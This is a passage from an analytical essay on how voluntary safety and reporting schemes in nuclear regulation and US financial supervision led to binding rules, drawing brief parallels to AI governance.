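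The staff's paper, enclosed with a letter from the NRC (1997) to the industry, gives the reasons. The voluntary system would cost the industry about $50 million less than a rule, produce data more than a year sooner and cover many more components. But the data would be less detailed, the NRC would be less sure that they were complete, and the public would see individual plants' raw figures only in special circumstances. The staff acknowledged that earlier voluntary databases had performed poorly. They expected better this time because utilities needed much of the same information to comply with a 1991 maintenance rule.

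The threat may also have been weaker than it looked, because the White House budget office had not approved the 1996 proposal. If the industry knew this, it made a substantial offer anyway.

| | Threat of 1980 | Threat of 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 of 62 plants enrolled, but only about 20% of failures reported | No systematic reporting of attempts, running hours and maintenance time |
| What the NRC proposed | Compulsory use of the existing database | Compulsory reliability data |
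| What the industry offered | INPO would run the database and check participation | EPIX, with more of the missing data |
| After | All standard commercial plants enrolled, about 65% of failures reported | Utilities began collecting the data in January 1997 |
| Outcome | Proposal deferred in 1981 | Proposal withdrawn in 1998 |

The comparison for 1996 is between kinds of data, because the NRC made its decision before EPIX had a participation record to judge. EPIX evidently became good enough to use, since by 2007 the NRC was relying on it for the average failure rates it published for pumps, valves and diesel generators at American plants.

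In both cases, poor cooperation led to a proposed mandate. The proposal improved cooperation, so the mandate was never adopted. The threat was credible because no utility could run a reactor without an NRC licence. INPO also gave the industry a way to deal with free riders, since its evaluators visited every plant and reported to the utility's chief executive. The industry's insurer for shutdown costs later required INPO membership, much as Thies had suggested.

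### Accident warnings before Chernobyl

Governments had begun planning for cross-border accidents some years before one happened. In 1982 an expert group at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, warned that an accident near a border could seriously affect neighbouring countries. Another group, with experts and observers from 19 countries, including the Soviet Union and the United States, met in May 1984 to work out how countries should warn one another.

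The IAEA's non-binding *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) suggested that neighbouring states agree in advance on a language or code, which events to report, and contacts who could be reached day and night. Under the guidelines, an accident was reportable if radioactive material might cross a border in amounts that could matter for safety. In practice, a state should alert its neighbour when it activated an emergency plan whose planning zone extended across their border.

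From 1977, some European countries signed bilateral agreements on notification, according to an IAEA article, but there was little support for a general treaty. GAO's *International Nuclear Safety* (1985) found that governments were reluctant to agree in advance on a legal framework even for helping one another after an accident, and had settled for guidelines.

### Sixty-eight hours

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1.23 a.m. on 26 April 1986. The authorities evacuated the nearby town of Pripyat the next afternoon but did not warn other countries. On the morning of 28 April, a radiation monitor at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant, more than 1,000 kilometres away, picked up contamination on a worker's shoes. Swedish scientists worked out that the material had come from the Soviet Union, and Swedish diplomats asked Moscow about it. That evening Soviet television broadcast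 a statement of a few sentences, almost 68 hours after the explosion.

No general treaty had required the Soviet Union to report the accident sooner. The guidelines would not have helped Sweden much either, because no Soviet plant's emergency zone came near it.

The IAEA's board met in special session the next month and called for government experts to draft a treaty. The experts drafted it in about four weeks that summer, and governments adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* on 26 September, five months after the explosion. The Soviet Union signed it on the first day. A state that has an accident must notify the countries it may affect "forthwith", either directly or through the IAEA. It must report the time, place and nature of the accident, and then supply what it knows about the release, the weather and its own protective measures.

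### What the accident added

In 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the Mayak plutonium works in the Urals, and thousands of people had to leave their homes. The Soviet government did not acknowledge the accident until 1989. The fallout had stayed inside the Soviet Union, and the accident led to no notification treaty. Chernobyl's fallout reached most of Europe. Britain, for example, restricted the sale of sheep from some upland farms and lifted the last restrictions only in 2012. Governments had to explain to their own farmers and parents why nobody had warned them.

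The accident also changed the position of the Soviet Union, the country with the most to hide. On 14 May 1986 its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, called for an international system of prompt warning. His government had been accused of concealment, so it had an obvious reason to support a duty to disclose. Its support removed the most likely obstacle to a treaty.

The convention drew on the earlier guidelines. It uses almost the same test for which accidents count, and much of its list of required information matches theirs. As with drug shortages, the content of the law came from a voluntary scheme, but the pressure to make it binding came from elsewhere. The duty was also fairly easy for states to accept, because it requires them to admit accidents that their neighbours would probably detect anyway and lets no inspectors into their plants.

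So the case only partly supports the weak claim. The Soviet silence was certainly a reason for the treaty, but a similar silence about Mayak had not led to one.

The duty to notify other countries covers only accidents. *Chernobyl*, a note in the *Michigan Journal of International Law*, recommended extending it to all nuclear incidents, so that countries would also hear about the smaller failures that can precede a disaster. The duty does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, though the five nuclear powers of the time said they would report those voluntarily.

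The convention also has no penalty for failing to report an accident. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive material that comes from reactor fuel. When the IAEA asked governments about it, none accepted responsibility. Scientists later traced the probable source to the southern Urals, where Mayak is, but Russia denied that the plant had released it. The convention may not have applied, because the amounts over Europe were too small to threaten health, but if it did, the responsible government failed to give notice.

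### Reviews by invitation

Since the early 1980s, the IAEA has sent international teams to examine the safety of nuclear plants, but only where a government invites them. Its safety standards are recommendations that national regulators choose whether to enforce. A 1994 treaty, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, requires its members to submit reports on their own safety and discuss them every three years, but does not require them to admit inspectors.

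On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. That June the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, asked governments to assess within 18 months whether their reactors could survive extreme natural events. He also wanted them to accept regular reviews by international experts. The agency could not visit all 440 of the world's reactors in a few years, so he proposed examining one randomly chosen plant in ten over about three years. He said in a speech published on the IAEA's website that the prospect of selection would give every operator a further incentive to meet the highest standards.

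At that rate, the average plant would have been reviewed once in 30 years. The incentive would have come less from the frequency of reviews than from operators not knowing when their plant would be reviewed. Under the existing system, a government could choose which plant reviewers saw and when.

The proposal still relied on states' consent, which they would give in advance so that nobody had to amend a treaty, according to an IAEA (2011) report on the conference. A government that withheld its consent would have kept its plants out of the draw. Agence Europe's *IAEA head wants to extend stress tests* explains that Amano wanted to avoid changing the agency's status because that would mean long negotiations among very divided members.

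### The governments that resisted

Some governments opposed even this. France's ecology minister, Nathalie Kosciusko-Morizet, said that a number of countries were wary of strengthening the IAEA's powers "for reasons of sovereignty", as quoted in CHEManager's *UN Atom Chief Yukiya Amano Urges Nuclear Safety Inspections, Tests*. Diplomats said the wary countries included developing countries and some that already had nuclear power. Press reports that September named the United States, China, India and Pakistan among the governments that wanted safety to remain a national responsibility. France and Britain supported Amano, and Britain compared his idea with the International Monetary Fund's checks on its members. But countries accept those checks when they join the fund, and joining the IAEA does not oblige them to admit safety reviewers.

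Amano reported wide support at the end of the June conference but said the agency did not have the money for the new work, according to CHEManager's *IAEA Head Sees Wide Support For Stricter Atom Safety*. The Action Plan on Nuclear Safety, which IAEA members endorsed in September 2011, asked each country with nuclear plants to voluntarily host at least one review of a plant's operations in the next three years, starting with older plants. It did not include random selection. Several European governments complained that the plan was too weak.

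Switzerland proposed a binding amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety that would have required countries to upgrade existing plants to limit radioactive releases. The United States and Russia were among the opponents, and in February 2015 the treaty's members adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

Chernobyl led to a treaty in 1986, but Fukushima, a disaster on a similar scale, did not. The duty proposed after Fukushima was much more intrusive, and the fallout caused little harm outside Japan. But the main difference from domestic regulation is that no authority stood above the governments that refused. The NRC could threaten to impose a rule on a utility, while the IAEA could only ask its members to bind themselves, and the members that objected helped decide the outcome. Britain's plan for international AI principles has the same limit.

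### Europe makes reviews a duty

The European Union took a similar idea further after Fukushima, when its governments agreed to test whether their plants could withstand earthquakes, floods and the loss of power and cooling, and to let experts from other countries examine the results. No binding law required these "stress tests", but all 14 member states with operating plants took part. So did Lithuania, which had recently closed its last reactor, and two countries outside the EU, Switzerland and Ukraine.

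In July 2014 the EU adopted Directive 2014/87/Euratom, which made peer review compulsory. At least every six years, member states must choose a safety topic together, assess their own plants on it, and invite the other members to review the assessment. They must publish the results and follow up on the findings. If an accident requires emergency measures outside the plant, the country concerned must also promptly invite an international review.

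The duty came a little over three years after Fukushima and followed complete participation, so it was not a response to any refusal. The stress tests seem to have made it easier by showing governments that they could let foreign experts examine their plants without losing control of them. Governments had also already accepted that the EU could legislate on nuclear safety. They can adopt such rules in the Council by qualified majority, so one or two reluctant states could not have blocked the directive, as objectors could block a consensus in Vienna.

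The reviewers still cannot order a plant to close or change its equipment, and each round covers only one topic. The first round, which began in 2017, covered how operators manage ageing plants. The second, from 2023, covered fire protection. Switzerland and Ukraine joined the first round voluntarily, although the directive does not bind them.

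## Finance: voluntary supervision and voluntary data filing

From 2004 to 2008 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, ran a voluntary supervision programme for American investment banks. All five of the big independent ones joined, but the programme still ended, and in 2010 Congress gave other regulators compulsory powers over such firms. Europe's nuclear reviews also became compulsory despite full participation. Also in the 2000s, the SEC invited companies to file their accounts in machine-readable form. About 1% did so, and within four years the SEC required nearly all of them to.

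### Derivatives dealers and a fading threat

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a share index. In the early 1990s, American securities firms sold many of them through affiliates that the SEC did not directly regulate. GAO called for tighter oversight in May 1994. That August, John Dingell, who chaired the House committee responsible for securities law, wrote to the SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, about a framework for these affiliates. Levitt turned to the firms, and the Derivatives Policy Group began work the same month.

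The group announced its plan on 9 March 1995, after Orange County in California had gone bankrupt and the British bank Barings had collapsed, both following heavy losses on derivatives or similar bets. Six firms, including Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch and Lehman Brothers, promised to send regulators a quarterly report on their 20 largest derivatives deals. The reports would identify customers only by code number, but regulators could ask for a name if the same code kept appearing, a sign that one customer accounted for much of the risk. The firms would also estimate their possible losses with their own computer models, and outside auditors would check that the firms followed the system.

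The Los Angeles Times' *Derivatives Sellers Agree to Police Themselves* (1995) put the six firms' share of the derivatives business at more than 90%. That must be their share of the business done by securities firms, because commercial banks, which had their own regulators, were larger dealers. In the newspaper's view, the firms clearly hoped to head off action in Congress. Levitt did not want a law either, and said he would not have known exactly what to ask for.

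Congress passed no law in response, but self-regulation may not have been the reason, because the threat of legislation had already weakened. The Democrats lost the House in November 1994, and by March Dingell was only the committee's senior minority member. In a House Committee on Commerce (1995) letter, he and Representative Edward Markey praised the reporting plan but asked how anyone would enforce it. They also noticed that, according to the overview, the firms had agreed to give new customers a written statement of the main risks, while under the detailed guidelines a firm merely "should consider providing" one.

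In December 1997 the SEC (1997) proposed another optional scheme, a lighter form of registration that securities firms could use for their derivatives affiliates to compete better with banks and foreign dealers. Congress exempted most privately negotiated derivatives from regulation in 2000 and did not require dealers to report them until the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. That was fifteen years after the six firms' promise and two years after losses on derivatives helped push the insurer AIG, which had never belonged to the group, into a federal rescue.

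### What the investment banks gave and gained

An investment bank such as Lehman consisted of a parent company and many subsidiaries. The SEC regulated its broker-dealers, the subsidiaries that traded securities for customers and for the firm. It did not regulate the parent or many of the other subsidiaries, where losses could build up and then bring down the broker-dealer. In 2004 the SEC created the Consolidated Supervised Entities programme to see the whole group. Goldman, Morgan Stanley, Merrill, Lehman and Bear Stearns joined, and each parent company agreed to:

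- let SEC staff examine its books and those of subsidiaries that had no other main regulator
- report regularly on the whole group's finances and risks
- calculate the group's capital by the international standards of the Basel Committee, a body of bank supervisors, and warn the SEC if the ratio fell below 10% or was likely to
- hold enough cash and easily sold assets to last a year without unsecured loans

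In return, the group's broker-dealers could use their own statistical models to calculate their capital, which is what a firm has left to absorb losses after subtracting its debts from its assets. Under the standard method, a broker-dealer deducts a fixed percentage of the value of its securities, in case their prices fall. If it holds $100 million of shares and the percentage is 15%, it deducts $15 million. Under the alternative method, if its model estimated a bad ten-day loss at $3 million and the SEC required three times that amount, the firm would deduct $9 million. It could use the other $6 million to support more business.

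Critics later said this change removed a limit on borrowing of 12 times capital. SEC staff replied that the limit had never applied to these broker-dealers, because they already used a different test that based their required capital on what their customers owed them.

The other reason to join was a 2002 EU directive, which required a foreign financial group operating in the EU to show that a regulator at home supervised the whole group. Otherwise it could face extra capital charges or have to set up a separate European holding company. The American banks had no such regulator until the SEC offered to become one. Joining the SEC's voluntary scheme let them meet the EU requirement, much as AI companies can sign the EU's code to show that they comply with its AI Act.

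Citigroup and JPMorgan Chase also used the capital method, but the Federal Reserve already supervised their parent companies. Several other large groups had parts that nobody supervised. Most of these groups could not have joined the programme, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), and joining was optional for the rest. But all the big independent investment banks took part, so low participation cannot explain what happened next.

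### Bear Stearns

Bear Stearns had assets of about 33 times its capital, so a fall of about 3% in their value would have wiped out the capital. Many of those assets were mortgage securities. After two of Bear's hedge funds failed in June 2007, SEC staff began monitoring the firm's capital and cash daily. Bear increased its cash and liquid assets from $7.6 billion in May 2007 to as much as $21 billion in early March 2008.

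This did not help for long. In the week of 10 March, rumours spread that Bear was short of cash, and lenders stopped renewing even loans backed by high-quality securities. The SEC had planned for firms losing access to unsecured loans for a year, but had not considered that they might lose secured loans too. On 16 March JPMorgan agreed to buy Bear with financing from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. By its own figures, Bear had met the programme's capital and liquidity standards throughout.

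Senator Charles Grassley asked the SEC's inspector general to examine the programme, and the report came out that September. It describes supervisors who often saw a problem and did little about it:

- Before Bear joined, they knew that its mortgage holdings were growing and had passed the firm's own internal limits. They did not try to limit them.
- They knew that the people managing Bear's mortgage risks were short of staff, sometimes lacked expertise and worked close to the traders they were supposed to check.
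- The SEC admitted four of the five banks before it had finished inspecting them.
- In March 2007 the chairman, Christopher Cox, began moving responsibility for inspections to a different division. Eighteen months later it had not completed one.

The SEC Office of Inspector General concluded that the programme had failed in its mission, but did not claim that these failings caused Bear's collapse. The division that ran the programme called the report fundamentally flawed, complaining that the inspector general had not interviewed its senior managers and that the outside expert had spent only three hours with its staff. It argued that Bear ran out of cash, not capital, and that no regulator anywhere had planned for such a run. The division compared itself to a builder who raises a ten-foot levee where world standards call for eight feet, then faces a fifteen-foot storm surge.

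That is a fair defence of the liquidity standard, but it does little to justify the missing inspections or the staff's inaction on mortgages. A supervisor does not need to foresee a panic to ask a bank to stay within its own limits.

### Did the right to leave weaken the supervisors?

Cox blamed the programme's legal basis. In the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), he said the previous six months had made clear that "voluntary regulation does not work". He argued that banks' ability to opt in or out weakened the supervisors' mandate. Staff had similarly told the inspector general that a bank's freedom to leave created tension whenever the SEC wanted to impose stricter demands.

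The logic is sound. If membership was worth 10 to a bank, the SEC could ask for changes that cost it up to 10. If they cost more, the bank would do better to leave. Cutting back on mortgage securities in 2006, while the market was booming, might well have cost Bear more than membership was worth. A law would have removed that limit. Amodei makes much the same argument about AI companies' voluntary commitments.

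But there is little sign that the SEC ever came near that limit. None of the five banks left before the crisis, and any that did would have lost both the capital treatment and their way of meeting the European rule. The inspector general's expert found no evidence that staff had pressed Bear to raise more capital before March 2008, formally or informally. The staff's reply also undercuts Cox. They said they had always believed they could require a bank to raise capital or shrink its balance sheet. If they were right, they did not use a power they had.

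The SEC did no better with some of its compulsory powers. The same division ran another programme that required broker-dealers in larger groups to file information about risks elsewhere in the group. According to the inspector general, nearly a third of the firms required to file did not, and the staff had not enforced the requirement. The staff looked closely at the filings of only six of the 146 firms they tracked. Compulsory supervision did not guarantee safety either. The Federal Reserve supervised Citigroup by law, but the government still had to rescue it in November 2008.

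Cox also had an obvious interest in blaming Congress, because any other explanation pointed to his own agency. Congress did bear some responsibility, since the legal framework it gave the SEC in 1999 for supervising investment bank groups let the groups choose whether to enter. Their right to leave was probably a weakness, and would have become apparent if supervisors had made expensive demands. But the documented failures came earlier, when supervisors decided not to make such demands.

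### What Congress put in its place

By late September 2008 the programme had almost no firms left to supervise. JPMorgan had bought Bear, Lehman had filed for bankruptcy, and Merrill had agreed to sell itself to Bank of America. Goldman and Morgan Stanley had applied to become bank holding companies, which placed them under the Federal Reserve. They chose compulsory supervision because the Federal Reserve, unlike the SEC, could lend to them in an emergency. Cox confirmed on 26 September that the programme was ending.

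In July he had asked Congress for a compulsory version, with powers to set capital and liquidity standards and to make a weakened bank sell parts of its business. President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act on 21 July 2010, almost 22 months after the programme ended. It gave most of these powers to other regulators:

- A new council of regulators can place a financial company that is not a bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision, with or without its consent, if its troubles could threaten the country's financial stability.
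- Large bank holding companies that took federal rescue money, including Goldman and Morgan Stanley, cannot escape the Federal Reserve by giving up their banks unless the council agrees. Lawyers call this the "Hotel California" provision, after the song about a hotel that guests can never leave.
- The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation can wind up a failing financial group, including its parent company. SEC staff had wanted a power of this kind after Bear collapsed.

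The "Hotel California" provision addresses Cox's complaint almost word for word. But the crisis explains the law much better than the complaint does. After watching Lehman fail, Congress would almost certainly not have left investment banks alone, even if the SEC's programme had rested on a statute. The act also kept one voluntary element, which allows a securities group that needs a home supervisor to satisfy foreign law to register for supervision, now with the Federal Reserve. The European requirement that had helped bring firms into the SEC's programme remained after the programme ended.

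Regulators have not used their compulsory powers to the full either. The council placed four companies under Federal Reserve supervision. A federal court overturned its decision on the insurer MetLife in 2016, and by October 2018 the council had released the other three.

### Accounts that software can read

American companies have long filed their accounts with the SEC electronically, but as pages for people to read. To compare the revenues of a thousand companies, an analyst had to copy a thousand figures by hand or buy the data from someone who had. A tagging language called XBRL lets a company attach a standard label, such as "net revenues", to each figure, along with its period and currency. Software can then collect the same line from every set of accounts at once.

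The SEC opened a voluntary trial of tagged filings in April 2005. The rule that created it, *XBRL Voluntary Financial Reporting Program on the EDGAR System*, let companies attach a tagged copy to their usual filing but did not let the copy replace it, so volunteering only added work. Nine companies joined that year. The SEC then offered volunteers faster reviews of their filings, and four months later it had 20, including General Electric and PepsiCo, according to Accounting Today's *More Companies Sign On for SEC's XBRL Project*.

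The number of companies filing voluntarily eventually passed 100. The SEC's *Interactive Data to Improve Financial Reporting* (2009) made tagging compulsory and would cover about 10,200 companies. Banking regulators had made XBRL reports compulsory sooner, and about 8,200 American financial institutions had been filing them since 2006.

The trial looks much less like a failure when measured by the size of the volunteers. Their publicly held shares were worth more than $2 trillion in total, an average of roughly $20 billion per company. A hundred large companies from many industries were enough to test the technology, but far too few for investors who wanted to compare companies, because a database covering 1% of companies is of little use for that.

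The SEC made tagging compulsory partly because it expected that widespread, mandatory use would encourage developers to write cheaper and better software, which would make tagging easier and the data more useful. Opponents replied that investors were not asking for tagged data and that the market should decide. But each company's tagging mainly benefits people who want to compare it with others, so a company has little reason to go first. The SEC described participation in the trial as increasing and built on what the volunteers had learned, and it did not accuse anyone of refusing to help.

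That experience shaped the rule. Volunteers and others had helped refine the list of labels, which had grown considerably since 2005. The rule kept some of the trial's protection against lawsuits, so for about two years a company would not be liable for an honest tagging mistake that it corrected promptly. The SEC used volunteers' answers to a cost questionnaire to estimate that tagging the main financial statements would take 125 hours the first time and 17 hours after that, plus $6,140 per filing for software and outside help.

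These estimates are open to doubt because most companies the rule would cover were far smaller than the volunteers, with simpler accounts but also fewer accountants. The trial was even less informative about footnotes, since its list of labels did not fully cover them. SEC staff had to use their own judgment to estimate the time footnotes would take, while outsiders' predictions ranged from 40 hours to several hundred. After complaints, the SEC made tagging the footnotes' text optional and required labels only for the figures in them, which cut its estimate for the first detailed filing from 100 hours to 70.

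It also started with the largest companies, so that smaller ones could learn from them:

| First accounting period ending on or after | Companies that had to start | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| 15 June 2009 | Those with publicly held shares worth more than $5 billion | 500 |
| 15 June 2010 | Other large companies | 1,000 |
| 15 June 2011 | All the rest, including smaller companies and foreign ones using international standards | 8,700 |

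A company that missed a tagged filing lost the right to use a short form for issuing new securities until it caught up. This gave the SEC the same kind of leverage that journal editors had when they rejected unregistered trials.

Participation was low and a mandate followed, but neither side was much to blame. If nearly every company had volunteered, the SEC would have had less to gain from a rule. But it had set up the trial to find out whether the technology worked, and once satisfied that it did, the SEC had little reason to wait for more volunteers.

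### The hedge fund rule

The SEC could require tagging because it already had power over what listed companies file. It had less power over hedge funds, which are private investment pools for wealthy people and institutions, and an agency's rule, like an executive order, needs authority from Congress. Regulators began to study the industry after the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed in 1998 and endangered many of its lenders. In December 2004 the SEC adopted a rule requiring most hedge fund advisers to register with it. A 1940 law exempted advisers with fewer than 15 clients, and the SEC had always counted each fund as one client, but the new rule counted every investor in the fund. Phillip Goldstein, who co-owned an advisory firm, sued, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the rule down in June 2006, less than five months after the registration deadline.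 In *Goldstein, Phillip, et al v. SEC* (2006), the judges pointed out that an adviser to a failing fund would tell the fund to do whatever kept it solvent but would tell an investor to sell, so he could not have both as clients. They added that the SEC could not get the regulation it wanted "by a manipulation of meaning". Cox announced that August that the SEC would not appeal, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006). Four years later, after the financial crisis, Congress abolished the 15-client exemption in the Dodd-Frank Act, and most advisers to private funds with at least $150 million in assets had to register by the end of March 2012.
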